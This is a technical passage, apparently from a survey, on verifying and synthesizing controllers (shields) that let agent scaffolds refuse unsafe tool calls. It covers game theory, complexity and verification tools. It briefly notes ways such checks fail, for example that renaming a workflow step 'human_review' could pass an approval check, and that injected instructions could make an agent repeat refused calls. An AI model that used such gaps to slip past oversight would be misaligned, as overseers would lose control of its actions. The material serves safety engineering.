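$$\langle\!\langle \mathit{scaffold}\rangle\!\rangle\, G\big(\neg\mathrm{BAD} \wedge \langle\!\langle \mathit{scaffold}, \mathit{LM}\rangle\!\rangle\, F\,\mathit{rolling}\big).$$

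The formula is true in state I. The scaffold can keep the release in I or F by refusing every proposal, and from either state the scaffold and the language model could together start a rollout if the scaffold stopped refusing. But a scaffold that refuses every proposal will never start one. The outer and inner parts of the formula are true because of different strategies, and no single program follows both.

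Module checking can also use ATL formulas as requirements. This combination can express more than CTL module checking or ordinary ATL checking, but it takes more computation.

### What the checks cost

Bozzelli, Murano and Peron (2020) collect the known results in *Module Checking of Pushdown Multi-Agent Systems*:

| Logic | Model checking | Model checking, fixed formula | Module checking | Module checking, fixed formula |
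|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | PTIME | NLOGSPACE | EXPTIME | PTIME |
| CTL\* | PSPACE | NLOGSPACE | 2EXPTIME | PTIME |
| ATL | PTIME | PTIME | EXPTIME | PTIME |
| ATL\* | 2EXPTIME | PTIME | 3EXPTIME | PTIME |

PTIME means that running time grows polynomially with the size of the input, and EXPTIME that it grows exponentially. For 2EXPTIME and 3EXPTIME, the growth is doubly and triply exponential. NLOGSPACE and PSPACE limit memory to a logarithmic and a polynomial amount, respectively. All the bounds are tight, so no algorithm can move a problem into a lower class unless the classes turn out to be equal. The 3EXPTIME entry corrects an earlier paper, which claimed that ATL\* module checking was no harder than CTL\* module checking. Bozzelli and Murano showed that it is exponentially harder.

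The "fixed formula" columns matter most for a scaffold, because the large exponents come from the length of the formula, which is short. Complexity grows only polynomially with the size of the game graph. But the graph itself can be very large if several agents run at the same time, because it needs a state for every combination of their individual states and so grows exponentially with the number of agents.

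Scaffolds that let agents start sub-agents to any depth have an infinite graph, because they must keep a stack of which agent is waiting for which. Bozzelli and colleagues study systems with such a stack. For these systems, CTL module checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, and it takes exponential time even for a fixed formula. For ATL\*, it is 4EXPTIME-complete. Limiting the depth of sub-agents makes the graph finite, and is the easier solution in practice.

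Checking also becomes harder if the players can't see everything. A language model normally doesn't see the scaffold's private records, so two situations may look the same to it, and it must then behave the same way in both. Under this restriction, CTL module checking stays in EXPTIME, but Bozzelli notes that the complexity for a fixed formula rises from polynomial to exponential in the size of the system. A modeller can avoid this increase by assuming that the environment sees everything. The scaffold is then checked against more environments than necessary, so a pass is still valid, but a failure may be a false alarm.

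The consequences are worse for ATL, because no algorithm can decide in general whether an ATL formula holds when the players see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen. Dantas and colleagues, who credit this result to Dima and Țiplea (2011), call this setting the realistic case for agents, since language models don't observe each other's internal reasoning. The difficulty comes from groups whose members see different things and still have to coordinate, such as a scaffold and a language model that can't read the scaffold's records. It doesn't affect $\langle\!\langle \mathit{scaffold}\rangle\!\rangle\,G\,\neg\mathrm{BAD}$ if the scaffold can see the whole game state, because the scaffold's strategy has to work against every opposing move, however much the opponents know.

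When every player sees the full state, tools exist even for ATL\*. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) present what they describe as the first implementation for full ATL\* on infinite runs. It converts the temporal part of the formula into an automaton, combines that with the game graph, and solves the resulting two-player game. They tested it on synthetic benchmarks and used its finite-run version on a cybersecurity scenario with an attacker and defenders. Checking finite runs was considerably faster than checking infinite ones. Most agent sessions end, so the finite version will often be the natural choice.

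### What researchers have checked in agents

*Agentproof* by Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) comes closest to the product search described at the start of this section. Developers often build agents in frameworks such as LangGraph or CrewAI, where they lay out the workflow as a graph of language model calls, tool calls, routers and human approval steps. Agentproof extracts this graph automatically from four frameworks. It then compiles each policy into a small automaton and searches the product of the graph and the automaton, returning a path to a violation if it finds one.

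The researchers wrote 18 workflows, each with 5 to 12 nodes, and 15 policies. The largest product had 24 states. They recorded ten random runs of each workflow and tested the policies on them. For two common kinds of policy, the exhaustive search found every violation that the random runs had exposed and one they had missed, in which an email draft skipped human review. Separate checks on the shape of the graph found defects in 5 of the 18 workflows, such as a drafting step with no connection to the sending step. Ten workflows had no human approval step. These rates are weak evidence about real agents, since the researchers planted representative defects. The shape checks took about a tenth of a second on a synthetic graph with 5,000 nodes.

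Agentproof assumes that any branch in the workflow can be taken. This is right when a language model picks the branch, but when ordinary code picks it, some paths may be impossible, and Agentproof doesn't measure how many false alarms result. One of the shape checks tests whether every reachable node can reach an exit. In CTL, this is $\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{EF}\,\mathit{exit}$, so it has the weakness described earlier. A loop in which the language model chooses between "revise again" and "send" will pass, although the model may revise forever.

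The policies need as much scrutiny as the workflows. Agentproof covers only safety requirements, so its version of "after a draft, eventually a review" requires a review before the next draft. Read literally, that permits a single draft with no review. More seriously, the example policy for deployment approval, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval after the deployment, so it allows the agent to deploy first.

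The extraction can also go wrong. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in its name. It treats an approval step without that word as a language model call, which causes a false alarm. The opposite error is more dangerous, because somebody who can edit the workflow could pass the check by naming an ordinary step something like "human_review".

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also uses model checking. Dantas and colleagues describe its design as a finite-state machine in which the language model is an oracle that may return anything, with separate requirements for memory, tool use, skills and the points where a human steps in. They describe these requirements as LTL in one place and CTL in another, while LTL appears in Fang's title. A check that lets the oracle answer freely covers every language model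 if the requirements are in LTL. But if some are CTL requirements that something stays possible, the check could pass even though a particular language model would break them.

A developer checking a scaffold also needs properties to check it against. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) states 31 in temporal logic. Of these, 17 apply to a host agent, which splits a user's task and assigns the parts to other agents and tools. The other 14 apply to each sub-task from creation to completion. The list includes safety, liveness, completeness and fairness properties.

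None of this work uses ATL. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, two of which were on verifying multi-agent systems. They found that neither used ATL, ATL\* or any other explicitly game-theoretic method. One was AgentVerify, and the other checked how a language model had divided tasks among factory robots. Both reduced the whole system to one automaton. The survey isn't exhaustive. Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026 and found 11 relevant papers that weren't among the 38.

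The absence of ATL matters less when checking a fixed scaffold against a safety requirement, because a search in which all the agents choose freely already includes every run in which they collude. ATL would instead help to work out which players have to cooperate before something can happen.

Dantas and colleagues also report that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, because the number of states grows exponentially with plan length. This limit applies when a checker builds its graph from one plan. A scaffold's game graph contains loops, so the release agent's seven states cover runs of any length. The graph's size depends on how many facts the scaffold keeps.

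### Language models that write the formulas

One of the papers missing from the survey, from June 2026, presents a translator from natural language into strategic temporal specifications, the family that includes ATL. A language model that translates a manager's sentence into an ATL formula is writing the requirement and may have no moves in the game that the formula describes, so such work is not necessarily ATL applied to language models.

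The proof already allows for the worst output of a language model that acts as a player, but not for a mistake in a requirement that the model writes. If the requirement is wrong, the checker proves the wrong thing, and no search of the game graph will reveal the mistake. Such mistakes have been common. According to figures that Dantas and colleagues cite, NL2Spec, a 2023 system that translates English into LTL, got 44.4% of translations right without help from the user and 86.11% right after the user clarified ambiguous phrases. Newer language models probably do better, but a person still has to read the formula.

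A language model can also write the game graph. In another study in the survey, GPT-5 converted plans written in ordinary language into state graphs and LTL formulas for a model checker. It achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.3% in judging whether a plan met its specification. The study didn't establish whether the generated graphs matched the plans.

Strategies are safer to delegate to a language model because the product search from the beginning of this section can check them. If a language model writes the scaffold's rule for when to allow *start*, that rule is fixed and only the other players' moves remain open. If the model had suggested "refuse *start* while releases are frozen", the search would have returned the same three-step counterexample.

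## Computing a controller for safety requirements

The counterexample *start*, *incident*, *completion* proves that the rule "refuse *start* while releases are frozen" is too weak, but it doesn't show which rule would be strong enough. Developers could change the rule and rerun the checker until it finds no counterexample. For a safety requirement, a short algorithm can replace this trial and error. It either computes the least restrictive rule that works or shows that no rule does.

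### Removing states until nothing changes

The algorithm works on the seven-state game graph, including BAD:

1. Let $W$ be the set of all states that aren't bad.
2. Remove from $W$ every state in which some uncontrollable event leads outside $W$.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

In symbols, with $Q$ for the set of all states and $B$ for the bad ones:

$$W_0 = Q \setminus B, \qquad W_{j+1} = \{\, s \in W_j : \text{every uncontrollable event in } s \text{ leads into } W_j \,\}$$

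Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm stops on any finite graph. Gu and Zhu call the remaining set $K^\star$. If the initial state is in $K^\star$, the controller allows a proposed action when it leads to a state in $K^\star$ and refuses it otherwise.

On the release agent the algorithm takes three rounds:

| Round | Removed | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
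| start | BAD | bad by definition | I, F, R, RF, L, E |
| 1 | RF | *completion* leads to BAD | I, F, R, L, E |
| 2 | R | *incident* leads to RF | I, F, L, E |
| 3 | nothing | | I, F, L, E |

Both *start* moves, from I to R and from F to RF, lead outside the final set. The controller must therefore refuse every *start*, and the only action it allows is *escalate*. State L is in the set because nothing can go wrong once a release is live, but no allowed move leads there, so the scaffold is safe but never releases anything.

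Gu and Zhu got the same result on their larger one-phase agent. Twenty-six of its 30 states survive, and none of them has a rollout under way. The fault is in how deployment works, so no controller can fix it.

### Why the remaining states are the winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which some controller wins. The proof that $K^\star$ is this set has two halves.

First, suppose the run is in $K^\star$. The controller allows an action only if it leads to a state in $K^\star$. A refused proposal leaves the state unchanged. An uncontrollable event can't lead outside $K^\star$ either, because the algorithm would have removed any state where that could happen. So the run stays in $K^\star$ and never reaches a bad state.

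Suppose the run is in a state that the algorithm removed. Either the state is in BAD, or an uncontrollable event leads from it to a state that the algorithm removed earlier. The same holds for that state, so a finite sequence of uncontrollable events leads to BAD. The environment player can let these events happen without making a proposal in between, so even a scaffold that can replace proposals has no chance to act and loses.

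The controller in the first half of the proof uses only the current state and the state the proposed action leads to. The second half rules out every scaffold, including those that remember the whole run. So for a safety requirement, a controller that remembers nothing beyond the current state wins whenever any controller does. This relies on how the modeller wrote the game graph, giving "live, then frozen" and "frozen, then live" different states.

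The proof also makes the answer easy to check. Anyone who distrusts the solver can confirm that the set it returns contains the initial state and no bad states, and that no uncontrollable event leads out of it.

A program that rescans the whole graph in every round can be slow. A better one keeps a list of removed states. It takes a state off the list, looks up the uncontrollable events that lead into it, removes the states they come from, and adds those to the list. Each state enters the list at most once and the program examines each event at most once, so the running time is linear in the number of states plus the number of moves, though the graph may be huge. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the same linear bound for safety games in general.

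### Why looking one step ahead isn't enough

In the release game, only *completion* leads directly to BAD, and a guardrail cannot refuse completion. A guardrail that checks only the proposed call therefore never refuses anything.

A more careful check would also cover the event immediately after the call. It would refuse *start* in F, since *completion* could come next. But it would still allow *start* in I, because the next event leads from R to RF or to L, and neither of those is bad. This check is the same as the developers' rule, so it has the same flaw. Fixing it requires checking two events past the call. A rollout with more stages could require checking even further, and the requirement doesn't specify how far. The algorithm doesn't need a distance set in advance, since it repeats until nothing changes.

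Bloem and colleagues make the same point with an even smaller game. If the system's output fails to match the environment's input, the game moves to a state that isn't itself bad. From there, the next input alone determines whether a bad state follows, whatever the system outputs.

### The most permissive safe controller

A scaffold that refuses *escalate* as well as *start* is also safe, but it refuses more than it has to. A controller is maximally permissive if it refuses only the actions that every winning controller must refuse. For safety requirements, the controller computed from $K^\star$ has this property.

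To see why, take any other safe controller and collect all the states that a run under it can reach. None of these states is bad, and any uncontrollable event in one of them leads to a state that is also in the collection. The algorithm therefore never removes any of them, so they are all in $K^\star$. Every action that the other controller allows in these states leads into $K^\star$, so the computed controller allows it too.

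This also shows that the maximally permissive controller is unique, apart from what it does in states that no run reaches. If there were two, each would have to allow everything the other allows.

A liveness requirement may have no most permissive controller. Suppose the agent may postpone a task but must eventually do it. A controller can allow one postponement or a hundred, but not an unlimited number, because the agent might then never do the task. Any limit can be raised by one, so there is always a more permissive controller.

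The unique controller is a good base for safety because developers can add any further refusals and the result stays safe without a new proof. Those refusals may, however, leave the agent with no way to finish its task.

### Keeping a way to finish

Gu and Zhu compute a controller that is both safe and nonblocking, meaning that a finished state always stays reachable. They start from $K^\star$ and add a second kind of removal, which takes out every state with no path to a finished state inside the remaining set. An uncontrollable event may lead into one of the removed states, so they have to run the first kind of removal again. They alternate the two until neither changes anything.

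In the release game, the finished states are L and E. Both I and F can reach E through *escalate*, so the second removal changes nothing. But suppose that nobody accepts escalations during a freeze:

- F no longer has a path to a finished state, because its only remaining move is *start*, which leads outside the set. The second removal takes out F.
- *Incident* now leads from I to a state outside the set. The first removal takes out I.

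Only L and E are left. The agent starts in I, so no controller is both safe and nonblocking. Both removals are needed to show this. The first alone leaves I and F, and the second alone leaves I because *escalate* still works there.

Something similar happens in Gu and Zhu's one-phase agent. If the supervisor can refuse the test verdict and the human review, 24 states remain after both removals. If both events are uncontrollable, only 6 remain, and in all 6 the run is already over. No rollout can safely start, so a run that holds an approval can never use it or finish. The supervisor can't stop the reviewer from approving, so the states before the review must be removed too.

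A safe and nonblocking controller exists exactly when the initial state remains after both removals, and in that case there is again a most permissive one. The computation is slower than for safety alone. Gu and Zhu's bound on the running time grows with the square of the number of states, because each round may search the whole graph and remove only one state.

Nonblocking is a weak guarantee because it requires only that a path to the end exists. A nonblocking system can still run forever, with the language model proposing *start* on every turn, the scaffold refusing each time, and *escalate* never happening.

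Gu and Zhu show that runs finish with probability one, but they assume that in every unfinished state the language model has some chance of proposing each action the controller allows, and that a refusal doesn't change these chances. They also assume that every possible outside event has some chance of happening. They acknowledge that a real agent may repeat a refused call at every retry, and an injected instruction could make it do so. A scaffold that can replace proposals doesn't need these assumptions, since it can hand the release to a human after, say, the tenth refused or empty proposal.

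### From the winning region to a shield

All of this computation happens before the agent runs, and it produces a table of the allowed actions for each state. For the release agent, only rows I and F matter, and both read "allow *escalate*, refuse *start*".

At run time, the scaffold turns the language model's output into a proposal, finds the current state's row in the table and checks whether the proposal is listed there. It updates the state after each allowed action and each outside event. The scaffold does no search, so a lookup takes about as long whether the table took a millisecond or an hour to compute. Adding a new tool or requirement means computing the table again.

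A component that corrects or blocks another system's outputs in this way is called a shield. Bloem and colleagues proposed shield synthesis for hardware designs that were too complex to verify, or that came from a third party without source code. Their method needs a few critical properties and can ignore how the design works, so one shield works with any design. The scaffold's game leaves out the language model for much the same reason.

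The shield can't just refuse a wrong output, though. A circuit has to output something at every clock tick, so the shield must replace the wrong output immediately. In the paper's main example, a controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield changes at least one of them to red. The paper's tool computed this shield in a fraction of a second.

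Replacing a wrong output, unlike refusing it, leaves open which allowed output the controller should have given. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly turns both lights green. The correct output could have been to leave the farm road green or to turn both lights red. If the controller gives the highway green at the next tick, that is correct in the second case and a new violation in the first. The shield therefore tracks every allowed output that could have been the correct one, and counts a later output as a violation only if it is wrong in all of those cases. This tracking can make the game exponentially larger than the automaton for the properties. The shield may also deviate from the controller for only $k$ ticks after a violation. If a second violation comes too soon, the shield still enforces the properties but no longer limits the size of its corrections.

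A scaffold that refuses a tool call has none of this trouble, because the call never ran and the state is unchanged.

Halting is the oldest of the three responses. Bloem and colleagues cite a method by Schneider that stops a program when it is about to break a rule, but they rule it out for circuits. Halting would keep the release agent safe if the scaffold halted at the first *start*, but the run would then end in I with nothing handed to a human. Halting during the rollout would achieve nothing, because the rollout completes anyway.

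Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error. Kim, Corsi and colleagues write in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this construction uses synthesis from LTL to ensure that the shield always has a safe action to offer, but works only with discrete states and actions. They add that many other shields can reach states in which no action meets all the safety requirements. This is a serious failure because a moving robot can't always wait. Their own shield replaces an unsafe movement with the closest safe one.

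A scaffold that can refuse tool calls has a safe answer as long as the run is in the winning region. Replacing an unsafe action is harder for a scaffold than for a robot, because tool calls have no natural distance between them. The scaffold can't compute the closest safe call to "deploy to production", so a person has to choose the fallback in advance. *Escalate* is an obvious candidate.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends shields to requirements about change over time. Its example is a car that must avoid a wall and respect limits on its speed, its acceleration and the rate at which its acceleration changes. If the game's state is only the car's position, a shield can't enforce all these limits from the current state alone. A limit of order $k$ (1 for speed, 2 for acceleration) concerns $k+1$ consecutive positions. The paper proves that a shield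 needs to remember at most the last $k$ positions, including the current one, and that for every $k \geq 2$ some games can't be won with fewer. A scaffold that limits spending over any five consecutive steps would similarly need to remember recent spending.

These histories quickly make the game large. Cano and colleagues reduce it by solving for position first, then adding speed, then acceleration, and discarding at each stage the histories from which the controller cannot win. On one simulated grid of about 540 by 120 cells, this staged method took 24 seconds, while solving for all the limits together exceeded the one-minute time limit. With a faster car and looser limits on the same grid, there was nothing to discard early, and every method ran out of time.

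In their simulations, the agent can choose only from the actions the shield allows. A scaffold can imitate this by offering the language model only the currently allowed tools. The scaffold still has to check the model's answer, because the model can write a call to a tool it wasn't offered and an incident may have changed the state in the meantime.

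## Requirements beyond safety, hidden state and unbounded data

The algorithm for safety requirements removes bad states, so it doesn't work for liveness requirements, which have none. For example, if every accepted request must eventually be answered or handed over, an agent violates the requirement only by leaving a request open forever. Synthesis tools therefore have to solve a game over infinite runs.

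### From a formula to a controller

The example is a support agent that works in rounds. In each round, a request may arrive and the language model may propose an answer. The scaffold can then allow the answer, refuse it, or hand the open request to a human. The handoff works only if someone is at the help desk, which can change between rounds. Every request that arrives counts as accepted, because a scaffold that could decline requests would win by accepting none.

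With $a$ for "a request arrives" and $d$ for "the agent answers or hands over", the requirement is

$$G(a \rightarrow F\,d).$$

A synthesis tool gets from this formula to a controller in four steps:

1. It translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which reads the run round by round and always has exactly one next state. Two states are enough here. The automaton moves from "clear" to "pending" when a request arrives and gets no response in that round, and back to "clear" at the next $d$. A run meets the requirement if the automaton is in "clear" infinitely often.
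2. It combines the automaton with the game graph. The graph has two states, "staffed" and "unstaffed", so the product has four positions.
3. It gives every position a number, called a priority. The scaffold wins a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. "Clear" positions get 2 and "pending" positions get 1. The result is a parity game.
4. It solves the game, which means finding the positions from which the scaffold wins and a strategy for winning from them.

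The scaffold cannot win this game from any state. The environment player can leave the desk unstaffed, send a request and have the language model propose nothing from then on. The run then stays in "unstaffed, pending" forever, so the highest recurring priority is 1.

Suppose the developers add the assumption that the desk is staffed in infinitely many rounds:

$$GF\,\mathit{staffed} \rightarrow G(a \rightarrow F\,d).$$

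"Unstaffed, pending" now has priority 0, and the scaffold wins from all four positions. It allows every answer, hands over an open request whenever the desk is staffed, and otherwise waits. Either the run returns to "clear" infinitely often, or the desk eventually stays empty forever and the highest recurring priority is 0.

In a parity game, the winner can choose each move from the current position alone, so the controller is again a table. This controller hands over in the first staffed round without an answer. To give the language model a few more tries, developers have to add a counter.

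The formula also has a gap, because a single $d$ discharges every earlier request. If the agent handles 20 requests at once, each needs its own $a_i$ and $d_i$, and the automaton has to track which of the 20 are pending. Those 20 Boolean facts make $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ states, and each further fact doubles the number.

### Where the two exponentials arise

Pnueli and Rosner showed that LTL synthesis is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case every algorithm needs time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Both exponentials arise in the first step.

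The usual translation starts with a nondeterministic automaton. To check $FG\,\neg\mathit{incident}$, the requirement that incidents eventually stop for good, the automaton guesses the round after which no more will come, and it accepts the run if some guess is right. Each state records which parts of the formula still have to hold. A formula with $n$ parts has $2^n$ such subsets, which is the first exponential blowup.

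A scaffold can't act on a guess, because the environment player chooses the future after the scaffold has moved. The tool therefore needs a deterministic automaton that follows all the guesses at once. Each of its states is roughly a set of the first automaton's states, which adds the second exponential. For a formula with ten parts, the first automaton may have 1,024 states and the second $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. Solving the game doesn't add a third exponential, because the number of priorities is far smaller than the number of positions.

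These are worst cases, and the support agent's formula needed only two states. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a tool that often avoids building the whole automaton. It labels each state with what remains to be satisfied. In the example, "clear" would carry the original formula, and "pending" would add $F\,d$. The tool can compute a state's successors from its label alone, so it builds part of the automaton, checks whether that part is enough to decide the game, and builds more if it isn't. It uses machine learning on the labels to choose which part to build next. A bad choice slows the tool down but can't produce a wrong controller.

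### What current tools can solve

The tool ltlsynt won the LTL synthesis track of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP. According to *Natural Synthesis*, it solved 1,297 of 1,586 specifications, and SemML came second with 1,295. SemML's developers blame a crash that was trivial to fix. They then ran the new version and its rivals on 1,585 of the competition's specifications, with 30 minutes for each:

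| Tool | Decides realizability | Builds a Mealy machine | Builds a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

The specifications vary widely in difficulty, which the totals don't show. All the tools solved 924 of them in under ten seconds, but there were 128 that no tool solved. A developer with a new requirement is therefore likely to get an answer almost immediately or not get one.

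Reasoning models now solve more of these problems than the dedicated tools. *Natural Synthesis* gave GPT-5.5 each specification and asked for either a circuit that meets it or an environment strategy that proves it unrealizable. A model checker tested every answer and returned a counterexample if the answer failed. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of feedback, which is 170 more than ltlsynt in the competition and 92 more than SemML 2.0's circuits. The comparison with these tools is rough because the hardware and time limits differed. Without reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications.

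The model checker determines which answers are accepted, so its test has to be strict. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) adds a test to detect controllers that satisfy the formula only by deadlocking.

All these results are for a fixed number of inputs. Building a controller that works for any number of simultaneous requests, called parameterized synthesis, is harder, and no algorithm can do it in general. *Natural Synthesis* tried it on 57 families of specifications, and its language models did almost as well as they had with a fixed number of inputs. But the model checker could test only particular sizes, so a circuit that passed might still fail at a larger one.

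### Cheaper kinds of requirement

Many requirements fit into GR(1), the class of LTL formulas mentioned earlier, which have the form

$$\bigwedge_i GF\,\varphi_i \;\rightarrow\; \bigwedge_j GF\,\gamma_j.$$

If the environment makes each $\varphi_i$ true infinitely often, the scaffold must do the same for each $\gamma_j$. The support agent's requirement fits this form once the game graph records whether a request is pending, because it then becomes $GF\,\mathit{staffed} \rightarrow GF\,\mathit{clear}$. Twenty requests give 20 goals on the right of the implication. A goal such as "from some point on, the agent sends no more reminders" doesn't fit, because it requires something to stay true forever.

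Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that such games can be solved in time at most proportional to the cube of the number of states. That is far better than doubly exponential time, but the cube of the million states above is about $10^{18}$, so the size of the graph still matters.

Gagliardi and colleagues reduce that size by not building the whole graph at the start. Their method takes a few of the plant's automata, computes a controller that does no more than keep them in states from which the goal is still possible, and shrinks the result by merging states whose differences don't affect the remaining automata. It then repeats this with the next few. The intermediate controllers deal only with safety, because a most permissive controller then exists, and it doesn't rule out any strategy that a later step might need. The last step computes a controller for the liveness goal. With the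 same underlying solver, this approach handled problems up to 1,000 times larger.

For tasks that end, LTL on finite traces is often the better choice. "Eventually" then means "before the run ends". The tool needs only an ordinary finite automaton, and the scaffold wins by reaching an accepting state, so the game has no priorities. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but the automata are easier to build and shrink. *Data, scripts, and results from SYNTCOMP 2024* (2024) lists a separate track for such problems. According to *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*, two of the three best tools in the 2023 competition, Lisa and LydiaSyft, search backwards from the accepting states. The third, Nike, searches forwards from the start, as does the paper's own tool, Tople.

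The modeller has to consider who ends the run. In the standard definition the scaffold ends it, so the support agent could win by closing the session before the first request arrives. If the customer can close the chat at any moment, the automaton must be in an accepting state after every round. The support agent can't meet this safety requirement, because a request may arrive while the desk is empty and the language model proposes nothing.

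A deadline also turns the liveness requirement into a safety requirement. If the agent must respond within ten rounds, counting the one in which the request arrives, the formula becomes

$$G(a \rightarrow d \vee X d \vee XX d \vee \dots \vee X^{9} d).$$

A violation now shows up after ten rounds, so the removal algorithm works and a most permissive controller exists again. The scaffold may let the language model keep trying as long as the scaffold can still guarantee meeting the deadline.

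The developers also need a stricter assumption, that the desk is staffed at least once in any ten consecutive rounds, because a desk that is staffed infinitely often can still be empty for ten rounds in a row. The counters also enlarge the graph. Each request needs ten values instead of two, which makes $10^{20}$ combinations for 20 requests. A single counter for the oldest open request is much smaller, but then the scaffold has to answer requests in order.

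### What the scaffold can't see

In all these games, the scaffold can observe the current state. It doesn't need to observe the language model's internal state, because the proof already covers every proposal the model could make. But it may not be able to observe the true state of a file, a database or a remote service, and the requirement may depend on that state.

In an earlier example, a deployment call times out. The true state is then either N (not deployed) or D (deployed), and the scaffold receives the same timeout in both cases. Suppose each approval permits only one deployment.

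The standard solution is to play on sets of states. After the timeout, the scaffold records the set {N, D}. A second deployment is harmless from N but breaks the requirement from D, so the controller must refuse it. If a status query is available, its result narrows the set to {N} or {D}, and in {N} the controller can allow another attempt.

*Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines the update in general. When the supervisor observes an event, it takes every state that the event can lead to from the current set. It then adds every state the system could reach from those states through events that the supervisor can't observe and hasn't disabled. A set is bad if it contains at least one bad state. The supervisor always knows the current set, so the game on sets has no hidden state and the removal algorithm works on it.

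The construction can add another exponential increase in size. A graph with $N$ states has $2^N - 1$ nonempty sets of states, which is 127 for the seven-state release game. With 20 Boolean facts, the number of sets has more than 300,000 digits. Usually a run can reach only a few of these sets, and the modeller can often avoid the construction by giving the uncertain fact a third value, "unknown", until a query settles it.

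The scaffold may also have to keep a secret. If it refuses refunds only to customers under investigation, anyone who sees the refusal learns about the investigation. Cui and colleagues compute supervisors that avoid such leaks. They assume an intruder who sees some events and all of the supervisor's decisions but doesn't know the supervisor's rules in advance. Each position in the game includes the supervisor's estimate of what the intruder knows, so the problem is again a safety game.

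The problem is harder if the intruder knows the rules beforehand, as when a scaffold's code is public. Changing a rule then also changes what the intruder can infer from each decision. Cui and colleagues solve this case when the intruder sees every event that the supervisor sees. They write that the general problem, without such a condition, has been open for almost 20 years.

### Several scaffolds with separate views

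A company may run a separate scaffold for each agent, with each scaffold seeing only its own agent's calls. Tracking sets of states no longer works in this case, because what the first scaffold should do depends on what information the second may have. That includes the second's estimate of the first's information, and these estimates nest without end.

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide whether two controllers with separate inputs can meet a given LTL requirement. In their proof, the requirement makes the controllers simulate a computer program. The environment player privately tells each controller when to start printing the program's successive memory states. If both start together, their outputs must be identical. If one starts a step earlier, its output must always be one program step ahead. Neither controller can observe when the other started, so the only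 winning strategy is to print the program's actual memory states. If the requirement also forbids printing a halted state, the controllers can win exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

The problem becomes decidable if the views are nested, so that each scaffold sees everything the next one sees. Each further scaffold can still add an exponential to the complexity. For agents, keeping one shared record that every scaffold reads and updates is usually simpler, as with the shared budget described earlier. The scaffolds then act as a single player with a single view, but every decision has to wait for the record.

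### Amounts, paths and recipients

Tool calls contain data, and a game graph built from true-or-false facts can't hold an arbitrary amount of money or file path. LTL modulo theories replaces the atomic propositions with comparisons from a theory such as integer arithmetic, for example $\mathit{amount} \le 500$. Rodríguez and colleagues also allow a formula to refer to a variable's previous value, written $\mathit{prev}$ here. A spending limit then becomes

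$$G(\mathit{total} = \mathit{prev}(\mathit{total}) + \mathit{amount} \;\wedge\; \mathit{total} \le 1000),$$

with the first step treated separately.

Replacing each comparison with a Boolean variable makes it possible to use an ordinary LTL tool, but it can reverse the verdict. In one of Rodríguez and colleagues' examples, the environment chooses a number $x$ and the system a number $y$. After a negative $x$, the next $y$ must be at least as large as the next $x$, and whenever $x$ isn't negative, $y$ must be smaller than $x$. The environment wins by playing −1 and then 1, since the second $y$ must then be both at least 1 and less than 1. If $y \geq x$ and $y < x$ become unrelated Booleans, the tool sets both to true and reports that the requirement is realizable.

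Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, explain how to keep the verdict correct. The method groups the environment's numbers by the responses they leave open. In their example, after an $x$ below 10 the next $y$ must be above 9, and if $x$ is 10 or more, $y$ must be at most $x$. The comparisons that involve $y$ are $y > 9$ and $y \le x$:

- If $x$ is below 9, the system can make either one true, or neither, but not both.
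- If $x$ is 9, it can make exactly one true.
- If $x$ is 10 or more, it can make either one true, or both, but not neither.

This reduces infinitely many inputs to three cases, so an ordinary LTL tool can solve the resulting game. At run time, one component identifies the input's case, the Boolean controller selects which comparisons should be true, and a third component computes a number that makes them true. The paper proves that such a number always exists. For the inputs 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, the shield keeps the proposed outputs 6, 5, 13 and 16 and replaces the final 11 with 10, the only value that meets both rules.

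This works because each comparison involves values from a single step. If a formula can relate a variable's value to its value at the previous step, an integer variable can serve as a counter that can be incremented, decremented and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so realizability is undecidable in general.

Two useful restrictions guarantee an answer. The first is to give up previous values. The controller can then remember whether the last amount was over $500 but not the amount itself, which is enough for limits on single calls. This restriction also requires a theory in which a program can decide the formulas that the abstraction produces. The second is to limit each variable to a finite range, such as 32-bit integers, which suits a running total.

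For formulas with previous values, Rodríguez and colleagues' counterexample-guided method starts by letting the environment choose those values freely. One of their examples, restated in dollars, assumes that every refund is below $10 and requires the scaffold's previous reserve to exceed the current refund. The scaffold can win by reserving $11 every time. But if the environment can choose the previous reserve, it can set both that reserve and the refund to $9 and win. The method detects that this reserve doesn't match the real one, adds a true statement that rules out the move ("if the previous reserve is below 10, then the scaffold chose a reserve below 10"), and tries again.

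When the environment gets extra moves, a "realizable" verdict can be trusted, but an "unrealizable" one may be a false alarm until the method has checked those moves. The method always terminates if the ranges are finite.

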